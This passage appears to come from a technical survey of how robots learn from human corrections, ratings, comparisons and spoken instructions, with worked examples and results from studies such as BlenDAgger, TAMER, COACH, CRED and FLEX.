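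Disagreement between networks mostly reflects how unfamiliar a situation is, so a robot that asks for help when its networks disagree can still miss its owner's preferences. For example, if the training data is full of cups going into the cupboard above the sink but the owner wants hers somewhere else, the networks will probably all agree on the cupboard, and the robot will put the cup there without asking. The owner has to step in herself when her preference differs from the training data.

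### Stepping in before the mistake

Human takeovers usually start after something has gone wrong, so much of what the robot learns from them is how to recover. A policy trained on many such examples may start to "recover" when nothing is wrong, for instance by backing away from a cup it was about to grasp correctly. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, try to prevent this by letting the operator intervene earlier. Through a headset, the operator sees the policy's proposed path for the gripper over the next second and a half, drawn in the real workspace and refreshed twice a second. In a task that involves putting a carrot in a pot, the path might head for the pot before the gripper has picked up the carrot. The operator then takes over before the arm follows it.

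The policy keeps making proposals during the takeover. The software pairs each rejected proposal A⁻ with the actions A⁺ that the robot carried out instead from the same starting point. Training continues on the original demonstrations and also minimises

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

where ℓ is the ordinary imitation loss for a sequence of actions, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression shrinks as the policy comes to fit the correction better than the proposal it replaced.

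With five episodes of corrections per condition, this raised average success from HG-DAgger's 44.0% to 70.3% for a diffusion policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a generalist model. The comparison changes two things at once, namely when people intervene and how the policy learns from it. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the two separately on the diffusion policy, using few demonstrations and 25 rollouts per figure:

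| Corrections | Training method | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Demonstrations only | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Without preview | Copy the correction | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| With preview | Copy the correction | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Without preview | Prefer correction to rejected plan | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| With preview | Prefer correction to rejected plan | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
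| Mixture | Copy the correction | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Mixture | Prefer correction to rejected plan | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

When the policy simply copied the corrections, stepping in early did not consistently affect success, but it did reduce needless recovery movements. Over 120 successful runs, policies that copied early takeovers made 21 such movements, compared with 214 for policies that copied ordinary ones. On the towel and carrot tasks, the largest gains in success came from combining early intervention with the new training method. On the lemon task, copying a mixture of early and ordinary corrections worked best.

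In the last row, where two of the five correction episodes used the preview and three did not, the new method did worse than no correction on three of the four tasks. This is a concern for home use, because an owner who sometimes catches an error early and sometimes late could easily produce a similar mixture. Jiang and colleagues report no study with novices, so it isn't known how consistently novices would step in early.

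### Blending the person's action with the robot's

A takeover gives the whole arm to someone who may be worse at moving it than the policy is. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, let the policy keep part of the control. The on-off switch gₜ gives way to a sliding weight α:

aₜ = (1 − α) · (person's action) + α · (policy's action)

The robot carries out this blended action, and the software stores it for training. If α were 0 throughout every correction, the method would be the same as HG-DAgger.

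The weight depends on three quantities. The similarity S compares the directions of the two actions, from 1 if they are the same to −1 if they are opposite. The confidence C is between 0 and 1 and falls as the camera images become less like those in the training data. The push M, also between 0 and 1, is how hard the person is pressing the controller. Then

f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

target α = f(S) · f(C)

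Suppose the robot is carrying a can towards a cupboard and the owner wants it slightly further left. Her action points almost the same way as the policy's (S = 0.9), the scene is fairly familiar (C = 0.8), and she presses gently (M = 0.3). Then f(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and f(C) = 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5. Their product is about 0.37, so the target weights are 37% for the policy and 63% for her. To avoid a jolt, the software sets α halfway between its previous value and the target at every step. If the policy starts with full control, its weight falls from 1 to 0.68, then 0.52, then 0.44.

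She can get more control by pressing harder. At M = 0.6, with everything else unchanged, the policy's target weight drops below 1%. It also drops almost to zero if she presses gently but at right angles to the policy's action. She can therefore steer towards the shelf she prefers even when the policy is strongly biased towards another one. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, since people rarely control all of these at once.

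Smith and colleagues compared blending with ordinary takeovers on two physical tasks. One was to scoop more than five almonds into a bag without spilling any and put the scoop back. The other was to open a cupboard, put a can inside and close the door. Each policy started from 45 demonstrations, followed by five rounds of 15 correction episodes. With experienced demonstrators, policies trained by blending succeeded at scooping almonds in 10 of 20 test runs, against 3 of 20 for ordinary takeovers, and at stowing the can in 14 of 20, against 8 of 20. Blending was ahead after every earlier round on both tasks. In simulation, it also did better at making coffee (27% success against 19%) and thawing food in a microwave (12% against 5%), while both methods levelled off near 90% on a simple pick-and-place task.

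The two experienced demonstrators were authors of the paper, so they knew the system well and knew which method they were using. The study with 14 novices is therefore more relevant to home use. The novices' average experience of controlling a robot arm was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each novice worked on one of the two tasks and used each method to correct two policies, the starting policy and one that had already had a round of corrections from the experienced demonstrators.

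With blending, the novices finished sooner and spent fewer steps intervening. The evidence is fairly strong, since the data are about 13 times as likely if the methods differ in speed as if they don't, and the corresponding ratio for intervention steps is about 20. But the study found no clear difference in the novices' reported workload or willingness to intervene, and there was some evidence that blending did not feel smoother to them.

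The policies trained on the novices' corrections differed more. On almond scooping, training on data from ordinary takeovers cut full success to 0% for both starting policies, even though the novices had followed the instructions. Training on data from blended corrections improved both policies on both tasks, and the results were better than with ordinary takeovers in three of the four comparisons.

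Even with blending, the novices' data brought smaller gains than the experts' data. The gap may partly come from the device rather than from lack of skill, since the experts used a virtual-reality controller on the physical robots and the novices used a 3D mouse. The novices attended only one two-hour session, and nobody did a second round that built on the results of their own first one. The study therefore can't show what would happen to a household robot after months of amateur correction.

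Smith and colleagues' findings suggest why blending works. With it, the robot's movements changed 57% less abruptly when corrections started and ended, and the corrections stayed closer to movements already in the training data. The exact formula seems to matter less. After three rounds of corrections on the simulated coffee task, the robot succeeded 5% of the time with takeovers, 27% with the full formula and 15% with a fixed half-and-half blend. The full formula mainly improves responsiveness. The arm took 0.20 seconds to follow the person with the formula, compared with 1.15 seconds with the fixed blend.

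When training the physical robots, Smith and colleagues also left out the stretches in which nobody intervened, because including them had made the policies worse. A person may let the robot carry on because they haven't noticed a problem, so a lack of intervention is weak evidence that the robot is doing well.

### Learning a goal from a push

Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* treats any teaching signal, including a correction, as a choice of what the person did over the alternatives. When the owner pushes the arm away from her laptop, she rejects the path the robot was about to take. The second reading of a correction uses both that path and the corrected one.

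Robots have traditionally ignored this information. A common controller makes the arm yield like a spring when someone pushes it and return to its original path when they let go, so the owner would have to hold it away from the laptop for the whole trip. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that the push is useful information about how the robot should do its task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further and tested it with users.

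Their robot has a reward function that scores each path on a few *features*, such as its length, its distance from the laptop and how upright the cup stays. The score is θ · Φ, where Φ lists the path's totals on the features and θ lists how much each one counts. The robot knows the features but not the person's weights. When she pushes, the following happens:

1. The software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, as if it were an elastic band with both ends fixed. The result is its guess at the path she would have preferred.
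2. It calculates the features of the planned path and of the pushed path.
3. It changes the weights by the difference, multiplied by a step size η:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η[Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)]

4. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the robot follows that for the rest of the trip.

The rule in step 3 comes from assuming that the pushed path is better than the planned one by the person's own weights. The software looks for the weights that maximize the pushed path's advantage over the planned one, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting estimate of the weights. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the rule.

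In the cup and laptop example, suppose features are scaled from 0 to 1 and η = 1. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on distance from the laptop and 0.5 on keeping the cup upright. Its planned path scores 0.2 for distance and 0.9 for uprightness. The owner pushes the arm to the left, which raises the distance score to 0.6 and leaves uprightness at 0.9. The weight on distance therefore rises from 0 to 0.4, and the weight on uprightness stays at 0.5. The robot now plans a path around the laptop even after she lets go, and it would also avoid a second laptop further along the path.

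In a simulation of this task, the robot learned to keep clear of the laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path, without changing any weights, needed more. Losey and colleagues then had ten people correct a physical arm that carried a cup over a laptop, tilted the cup or held it too high. People used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it merely yielded. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the yielding arm, but did not find it any more predictable. One participant, who could see that the arm's path had changed but not that its goal had, said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

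### Accidental pushes

It is hard to push a cup sideways without also tilting it. Suppose the owner's push gives the same 0.6 for distance from the laptop but lowers uprightness from 0.9 to 0.7. The rule again raises the weight on distance to 0.4, but it also cuts the weight on uprightness from 0.5 to 0.3. She wanted to protect her laptop, but the rule treats every effect of her push as intentional, so the robot now gives less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling.

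To remedy this, Losey and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, distance from the laptop changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.2, so the weight on uprightness stays at 0.5. They tested this on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull the arm towards her body. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the features together, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

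A study with twelve people gave a more mixed result. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time led to more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the tilt weight from unintended changes, but the robot learned the height less well, perhaps because it treated a push that changed the tilt more than the height as a correction to the tilt alone. People rated the robot that updated a single feature per push as less prone to picking up unintended lessons, but they spent about as much time and force correcting it as they did the other robot.

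Neither study provides much evidence about non-experts. None of the participants had used this robot before, but all ten in the first study and eleven of the twelve in the second had technical backgrounds. The researchers also showed them the path they were supposed to teach, and in the second study told them which features the robot used and how it would learn from a push. An owner at home would have to rely on her own idea of where the cup should go.

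The software can also misread pushes if it considers them one at a time. To steer a cup around a laptop, the owner may push the arm left before it reaches the laptop and right again after it has passed. Considered alone, the second push seems to mean that the owner wants the arm to move back towards the laptop. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method for interpreting such pushes together.

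A harder problem arises when the reason for a push is missing from the robot's list of features. If the owner pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats, the rule will still change some weight. The robot might infer that she likes long paths or wants cups near the window. Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not help, because every set of weights the robot considers is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) therefore checks how well the known features can explain the push, and uses the result to set how much the robot learns from it. This can keep the robot from learning a false preference, but it does not add the missing feature for cats.

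## Rating and comparing what the robot does

An owner who wants to push a robot's arm away from her laptop has to be within reach, act in time and know where the arm should go instead. She can judge the robot's actions from a distance, even if she couldn't do the task herself. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare such teachers to sports coaches in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009), Knox, Fasel and Stone argue that criticising a robot takes less mental effort than driving it by remote control, and that some robots have too many joints to drive with any simple controller.

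But a rating leaves out what the robot should do instead, and this loss can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a kitchen has eight shelves, and the robot has no idea which one is for the cups. If the owner names the shelf, she gives the robot three bits, since 8 = 2³. A yes-or-no judgement gives at most one bit on average. If she presses "bad" after the robot tries one shelf, seven remain, so she has given it only about 0.19 bits.

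### Learning to predict the person's judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented a method that learns what its trainer approves of and then does that. They called it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It works as follows:

1. The learner takes an action, and the person watches.
2. The person presses a key for good (+1) or bad (−1), or does nothing.
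3. The software divides the press among the recent actions it could refer to.
4. It compares the press with the judgement it had predicted for those actions, and adjusts its predictions to reduce the gap.
5. In the new situation, it predicts the person's judgement of every available action, and the learner takes the one with the highest prediction.

Step 3 is necessary because people react slowly compared with a machine that acts several times a second. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds. The software assumed that a press came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it was about, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it started too recently for anyone to have responded to it. The action before it overlaps the first quarter of the range and gets 25% of the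 credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER does not plan ahead to collect future praise. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because the person has already considered the consequences when rating an action. An owner who sees the robot carrying a dripping mug towards the bookshelf presses "bad" before there is a puddle. TAMER also needs no separate way of trying new things. Each "bad" lowers the predicted rating of one action until another action has the highest, and the robot then tries that one, so it finds out what to do by elimination. When the person presses nothing, TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged, since she may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

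Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks with trainers who knew nothing about how it worked, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine people taught it the puzzle game Tetris, and after two practice runs their learners cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. Programs that learned alone cleared between zero and five lines at that stage, though the best cleared hundreds of thousands after playing thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the learner could not improve further. In the other task, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well on this task as the fifteen who had one, or slightly better.

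*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple prediction formula with a neural network that worked from the screen images of a bowling video game. After seven minutes of training, its learners outscored their trainers on average. This supports the comparison with coaches, at least for a game in which anyone can see how many pins have fallen.

### When suggesting is easier than judging

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used the same hill-climbing car but got a less favourable result for ratings. They recruited 20 students with no experience of machine learning and explained the best strategy to all of them. Ten then approved or disapproved of the car's last action, while the other ten suggested whether it should accelerate left or right next. The suggestions were correct about twice as often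 as the ratings.

Bignold and colleagues think the main reason was timing. Each step lasted half a second, and their software, unlike TAMER, credited a press to a single step. A late "bad" could therefore land on a different action that deserved praise, whereas a late "left" was usually still good advice because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. Participants who judged actions also approved 66% of the time on average, which fits earlier findings that people would rather reward a learner than punish it. This preference matters for TAMER too, because it learns nothing when an owner shows disapproval by staying silent.

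Suggesting an action in this game was no more work than judging one, because it took only one key press. Supplying the right action is much harder for a robot arm with six or seven joints. The advantage of judging therefore depends on how hard the action is to produce. A robot that must choose between two shelves might do better to ask "left or right?" than to wait for a rating.

### The virtual dog

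TAMER predicts the person's judgement from the situation and the action. This assumes that people judge the same action the same way, whatever the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog.

Their participants, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to train the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participants set a slider between punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (praise or treats).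 The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

The dog did not actually learn anything, because the researchers had programmed all its movements. It behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so the first step of that round was the same for all participants and only the dog's history differed.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | What the third round looked like | Median score | Mean score |
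|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright | No change | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | A decline | −18 | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it when it was a decline or no change. Scores were lowest for no change, but not significantly lower than for decline. Only the scores for formerly bad dogs differed clearly from those of the other two groups. The instructions asked for speed and the detour was slow, so the punishment may have had little to do with the dog's history, but the praise is harder to explain without that history.

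This is a problem for any algorithm that treats the scores as a reward. A reward function gives one fixed number to an action in a situation, so it can't give the same action both 24 and −23.5. Suppose the robot has been leaving cups on the counter, then puts one on the kettle shelf, but at the wrong end. Its owner presses "good". A month later it usually puts the cup in exactly the right place, so when it uses the wrong end again, she presses "bad". An algorithm that averages the two presses treats her as indifferent to which end the robot uses.

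A learner that tries to collect praise can also find a loop that earns it repeatedly, such as taking a cup off the shelf and putting it back. Earlier researchers had already seen this problem. TAMER avoids such loops because it considers only the next judgement, but it cannot represent the learner's history. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the learner improved, and they chose a prediction method that could keep adjusting. Its predictions would still lag behind the trainer's current standard.

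### Feedback as better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed reading feedback as a comparison with what the learner normally does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is how well they will go if it follows that policy from s onward.

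In the cup example, suppose the owner values leaving the cup on the counter at 0, putting it at the wrong end of the shelf at 6, and putting it in the right place at 10. While the robot nearly always uses the counter, V is about 0, so the wrong end has an advantage of 6 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always finds the right place, V is about 10, and the wrong end has an advantage of −4. The advantage of the right place shrinks from 10 to almost 0 as the robot adopts it, so the owner can gradually stop praising it without causing the robot to unlearn it.

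Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's feedback f directly in place of the advantage:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

In this formula, θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is a step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change those numbers to make action a more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it.

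The dog experiment shows that people's feedback doesn't quite match the advantage. A dog that takes its usual detour is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it some of their worst scores. The advantage explains why they praised improvement but not why they punished a lack of progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera image to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller. The software applied each press to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three behaviours that the trainer taught directly, but not the two built up from simpler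 parts.

One of TAMER's failures shows how it differs from COACH. The trainer used a rapid burst of praise to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer praised it once, but it then drove forward. The single +1 was lower than the score TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction until it was below the one for driving. For example, if TAMER had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving, the robot would drive once the prediction for staying fell below 3. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

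One of the paper's authors trained the robot in these tests, using the strategies COACH was designed to exploit. The dog experiment is evidence of how ordinary people give feedback, but the TurtleBot results don't show that a novice could teach a robot five behaviours in ten minutes.

### From a choice to a reward function

A shifting standard does less harm if the owner compares two attempts at once, because it affects both of them equally. Methods that learn from comparisons usually assume that the person has a hidden score R for each attempt and tends to pick the higher one, with some mistakes. The most common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

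P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the robot carries a cup across the table along two paths. Path A, which avoids the laptop, is worth 2 to the owner, and path B is worth 1. The probability that she picks A is e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. With equal scores, she picks each path half the time, and with a gap of 3, she picks the better path 95% of the time.

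The robot uses the formula in reverse to work out the scores from her choices. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two explanations, that she cares about the laptop or that she cares about speed. If she cares about the laptop, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If she cares about speed, the values are swapped. She picks A, which has a 73% chance under the laptop explanation and a 27% chance under the speed explanation, so the robot raises the probability of the laptop explanation to 73%. If she makes the same choice again, it rises to 88%. Real systems do the same with many possible reward functions, each with its own feature weights.

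Each choice between two attempts gives the robot at most one bit of information. To distinguish 1,024 equally likely reward functions, it needs at least ten comparisons, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Ten are enough only if the teacher never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If she gives the expected answer only 73% of the time, each choice carries about 0.16 bits, and it takes more than 60 choices to provide as much information as ten certain answers. Ranking four attempts can provide up to 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders, but she has to watch and remember all four.

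In practice the robot can often stop sooner, because many of the 1,024 functions may lead it to carry the cup along the same path, and it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

### Choosing what to ask

Each answer gives the robot little information, so it matters which two attempts it shows. A popular approach, *volume removal*, chooses the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explain how this goes wrong with a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres a second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, the question that splits the range in half is whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second, but she can't see the difference and has to guess.

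They also prove that the best possible question by this measure is to show the same path twice. Under every candidate, the person has a 50% chance of picking either one, so any answer makes the method halve every candidate's weight and count this as half the volume removed. But the robot learns nothing from the answer, because the candidates' weights relative to each other stay the same.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest *information gain*, which is

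(robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty when answering)

Both are in bits. The second term is an average over the candidate reward functions, since the robot doesn't know which one is hers. Three questions that the robot considers equally unpredictable can have very different values:

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
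| The same path twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paths she would choose between with 73% reliability | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Paths between which she has a clear preference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ideal question is easy for the person to answer and has an answer the robot cannot predict. The robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. If answering takes time or other effort, the robot should stop once no question is useful enough to justify that effort.

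In the user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot reaching for an object. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues did not compare the learned behaviours on the physical robot. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes a person poorly, their method may also misjudge which questions that person finds easy.

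The robot can only ask about attempts it has generated. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates better ones by taking several very different guesses about the person's weights and planning the best path for each. The robot then shows the person the two paths with the largest information gain. CRED also rearranges the scene in simulation. If a phone always lies next to a bowl of fruit, every path that avoids one avoids the other, so no comparison can reveal which of the two matters to the person. If the phone is moved to the other end of the table, a single comparison might reveal it.

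Tung and colleagues asked 25 people to teach two preferences with six comparisons each. For a robot carrying coffee over a table, the median correlation between the learned and the true reward was 0.97 with CRED's comparisons, 0.75 with random paths in random scenes, and 0.51 with variations on the robot's current best guess. For a delivery robot that had to avoid asphalt roads, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All these differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. People also found CRED's comparisons easier. Six answers were enough partly because the reward functions had only four or five weights, of which one or two mattered much. The researchers also told participants which preference to teach, so nobody had to work out what they wanted.

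### Too many rounds, and not how people teach

Bıyık, who helped develop these methods, also criticizes them. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) argues that each rating or comparison provides so little information that a robot may need even more interactions than it would need demonstrations, which is more than ordinary users can be expected to put up with. It adds that rating and comparing are odd ways to teach, since people usually teach each other by doing the task themselves or by talking about it. A rough calculation supports the first criticism. Ten comparisons between pairs of 20-second attempts take almost seven minutes just to watch, whereas the novices who taught a robot simple tasks by guiding its arm needed about 20 seconds for a demonstration.

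If people teach a robot by judging its attempts, somebody also has to produce those attempts, including the bad ones. For example, the robot may have to carry coffee above its owner's laptop to find out how much she minds. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed participants simulated motions because running arbitrary motions on the real robot would have been unsafe, and a safety filter would have removed the unacceptable behaviour that the questions were about. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) raises the same concern about robots that learn from comparisons while they explore.

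One remedy is to get more information from each answer. Bıyık describes interfaces in which people also indicate how much better the preferred attempt was, or whether they want more or less of something, such as speed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, some participants first read an explanation that named what the robot was unsure about, such as the laptop, so they could focus on it.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to narrow the possibilities beforehand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot forms a first estimate from demonstrations and uses comparisons only to refine it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* groups users with similar tastes, pools their feedback and learns a small set of policies. If a robot came with eight such policies, three clear answers could be enough to pick one. This would suit an owner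 with common preferences better than one with unusual preferences, such as a separate shelf for a child's cup.

These replies address the number of rounds, but they do little to make rating and comparing more natural. Most also lack a test in which ordinary people taught a physical robot from start to finish. Tung and colleagues ran their learned rewards on physical robots, but only as a video demonstration.

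The strongest recent results on real robots in Bıyık's overview come from other teaching signals. In ReWiND, the user describes a new task in words, and software trained on videos of other tasks scores the robot's progress as it practises. After an hour of practice, a two-armed robot succeeded about five times as often as before. This method avoids the workload problem because the software does all the rating. In HAND, a person does the task once with a bare hand, and the software finds similar movements in the robot's earlier recordings and trains on those. A physical arm learned long tasks this way in under four minutes.

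Neither method would help much when only the person can feel whether the robot is doing well. Bıyık and collaborators used both ratings and comparisons to learn which gaits suited people wearing a robotic leg exoskeleton. A wearer can't demonstrate a comfortable gait to the machine that is moving her legs, and a camera can't measure her comfort, but after a few steps she can say whether the gait felt better than the last one.

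## Teaching in words

An owner can use words to teach the robot about a sleeping cat even if cats aren't on its list of features, which she can't do by pushing it. When she says "Keep hot drinks away from the cat", she names the thing that matters but doesn't say how far away the drinks should stay or whether the rule also covers the dog. In most current systems, a large language model fills in these details.

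### Commands, corrections and rules

"Bring me the blue cup" is a command that applies only now. "Not so high", said while the arm is moving, is a correction. "Cups go on the shelf by the kettle" is a rule that the owner expects the robot to keep following.

Giving a robot a command does not change its policy. Many generalist models are *vision-language-action* models, which take a written instruction alongside the camera image, and they can be sensitive to the instruction's wording. In *RoboThink* (2026), a policy failed in about half of its episodes when requests were rephrased, for example from "turn on the stove" to "The stove needs to be on now". When the request changed after the robot had started, the policy completed the new task only 7% of the time, though this rose to 91% if the robot first retraced its movements to a position from which the policy could carry out the task.

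A correction is teaching only if the robot stores something from it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds the resulting nudge to the policy's actions on later attempts. After the researchers moved the base of a physical arm, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts at picking and placing familiar objects without such corrections, and in all 30 with them.

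The robot has stored something, since it behaves differently next time, but it applies the nudge at the same moment in every attempt, whatever its camera shows. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures. A new table height would need a new sentence. The method also works only when the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far or too weakly, which accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions. About half failed because the policy got the task wrong, for instance by taking the wrong bowl when asked for "the middle bowl". The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it isn't known how well novices would judge the size and timing.

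### Choosing among known skills

The simplest way to turn a sentence into lasting behaviour is to have a language model arrange skills that the robot already has. Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Cocobo* with 16 people who had little programming experience. The service robot had five commands: wait for a wake word, go to a place, say something, ask something, and check whether a person is in front of it. Users described a routine in conversation. The language model then wrote a program from these commands and drew it as a flowchart that users could edit. All 16 completed three tasks, but only 10 within the time limit.

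That robot could not have picked up a cup, however clearly someone described the task. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to get past this limit with MEMO, which writes code for new skills. Their 20 participants, seven of whom had no robotics experience, watched a simulated robot and told it what it was doing wrong. MEMO stored each remark with the action and object it concerned, and also stored code that had worked. A language model then merged similar remarks and dropped any that conflicted with the working code.

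On five new simulated tasks, with five trials each, the robot succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% when it kept the remarks but did not merge them, and about 30% with no stored remarks. Unmerged remarks sometimes interfered with the task. When the robot had to pour from a can, it looked up irrelevant remarks and succeeded only 40% of the time, whereas with merged remarks it always succeeded. On a physical arm, where people could add further corrections, merging raised success only from 84% to 88% but reduced the corrections needed per attempt from 2.2 to 1.5.

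Pooling advice from many people makes sense for opening doors, since most doors open similarly. It could be a problem for an owner with an unusual preference, because the step that removes contradictory advice might remove hers.

### Changing what the reward function attends to

Robots that learn from pushes change the weights in a reward function, but they can misread a push that has several effects at once. Words can tell them which effect the person intended. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues' *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model reads the remark that comes with a push and estimates which features it concerns, how much their weights should change, and how sure it is. For each feature, the most probable change in weight is

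(ΔΦ + μ/v) / (1/p + 1/v)

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, μ is the change in weight that the model estimates from the words, and v is large when that estimate is uncertain. The term p is how freely the weight can change, and it is large for features the person mentioned and tiny for the rest.

The push raised the score for distance from the laptop by 0.4 but accidentally lowered the score for uprightness by 0.2. If the owner also says "Stay away from my laptop!", the values for distance might be p = 1, μ = 1 and v = 0.25, and its weight would rise by (0.4 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.88. She did not mention the tilt, so p might be 0.01 for uprightness, and its weight would fall by only 0.002. A vague "Stay away!" might give μ = 0.5 and v = 2 for distance, which would raise its weight by only 0.43.

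In simulated driving and arm tasks, this cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone. But the formula can only adjust features the robot already has, so it would not help with the cat.

FLEX, the system from MIT and New York University, can add the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how a language model edits the robot's list of features after each correction:

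1. **Add.** The model checks whether the existing features can express the correction. If they can't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalize.** It guesses the purpose of the correction and broadens the features to match.
3. **Mask.** It goes through the features one by one and removes those it considers irrelevant.

For example, when a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the last step removes a feature about a bowl. The sentence thus determines which features the robot considers, and the robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each one.

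The researchers tested FLEX on small grid worlds in which a robot had to avoid hazards such as a stove. They scored each result from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

| Edits the correction called for | FLEX | Method that can only add features | Language model rewriting the list in one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
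| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On a simulated arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well over a series of five. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

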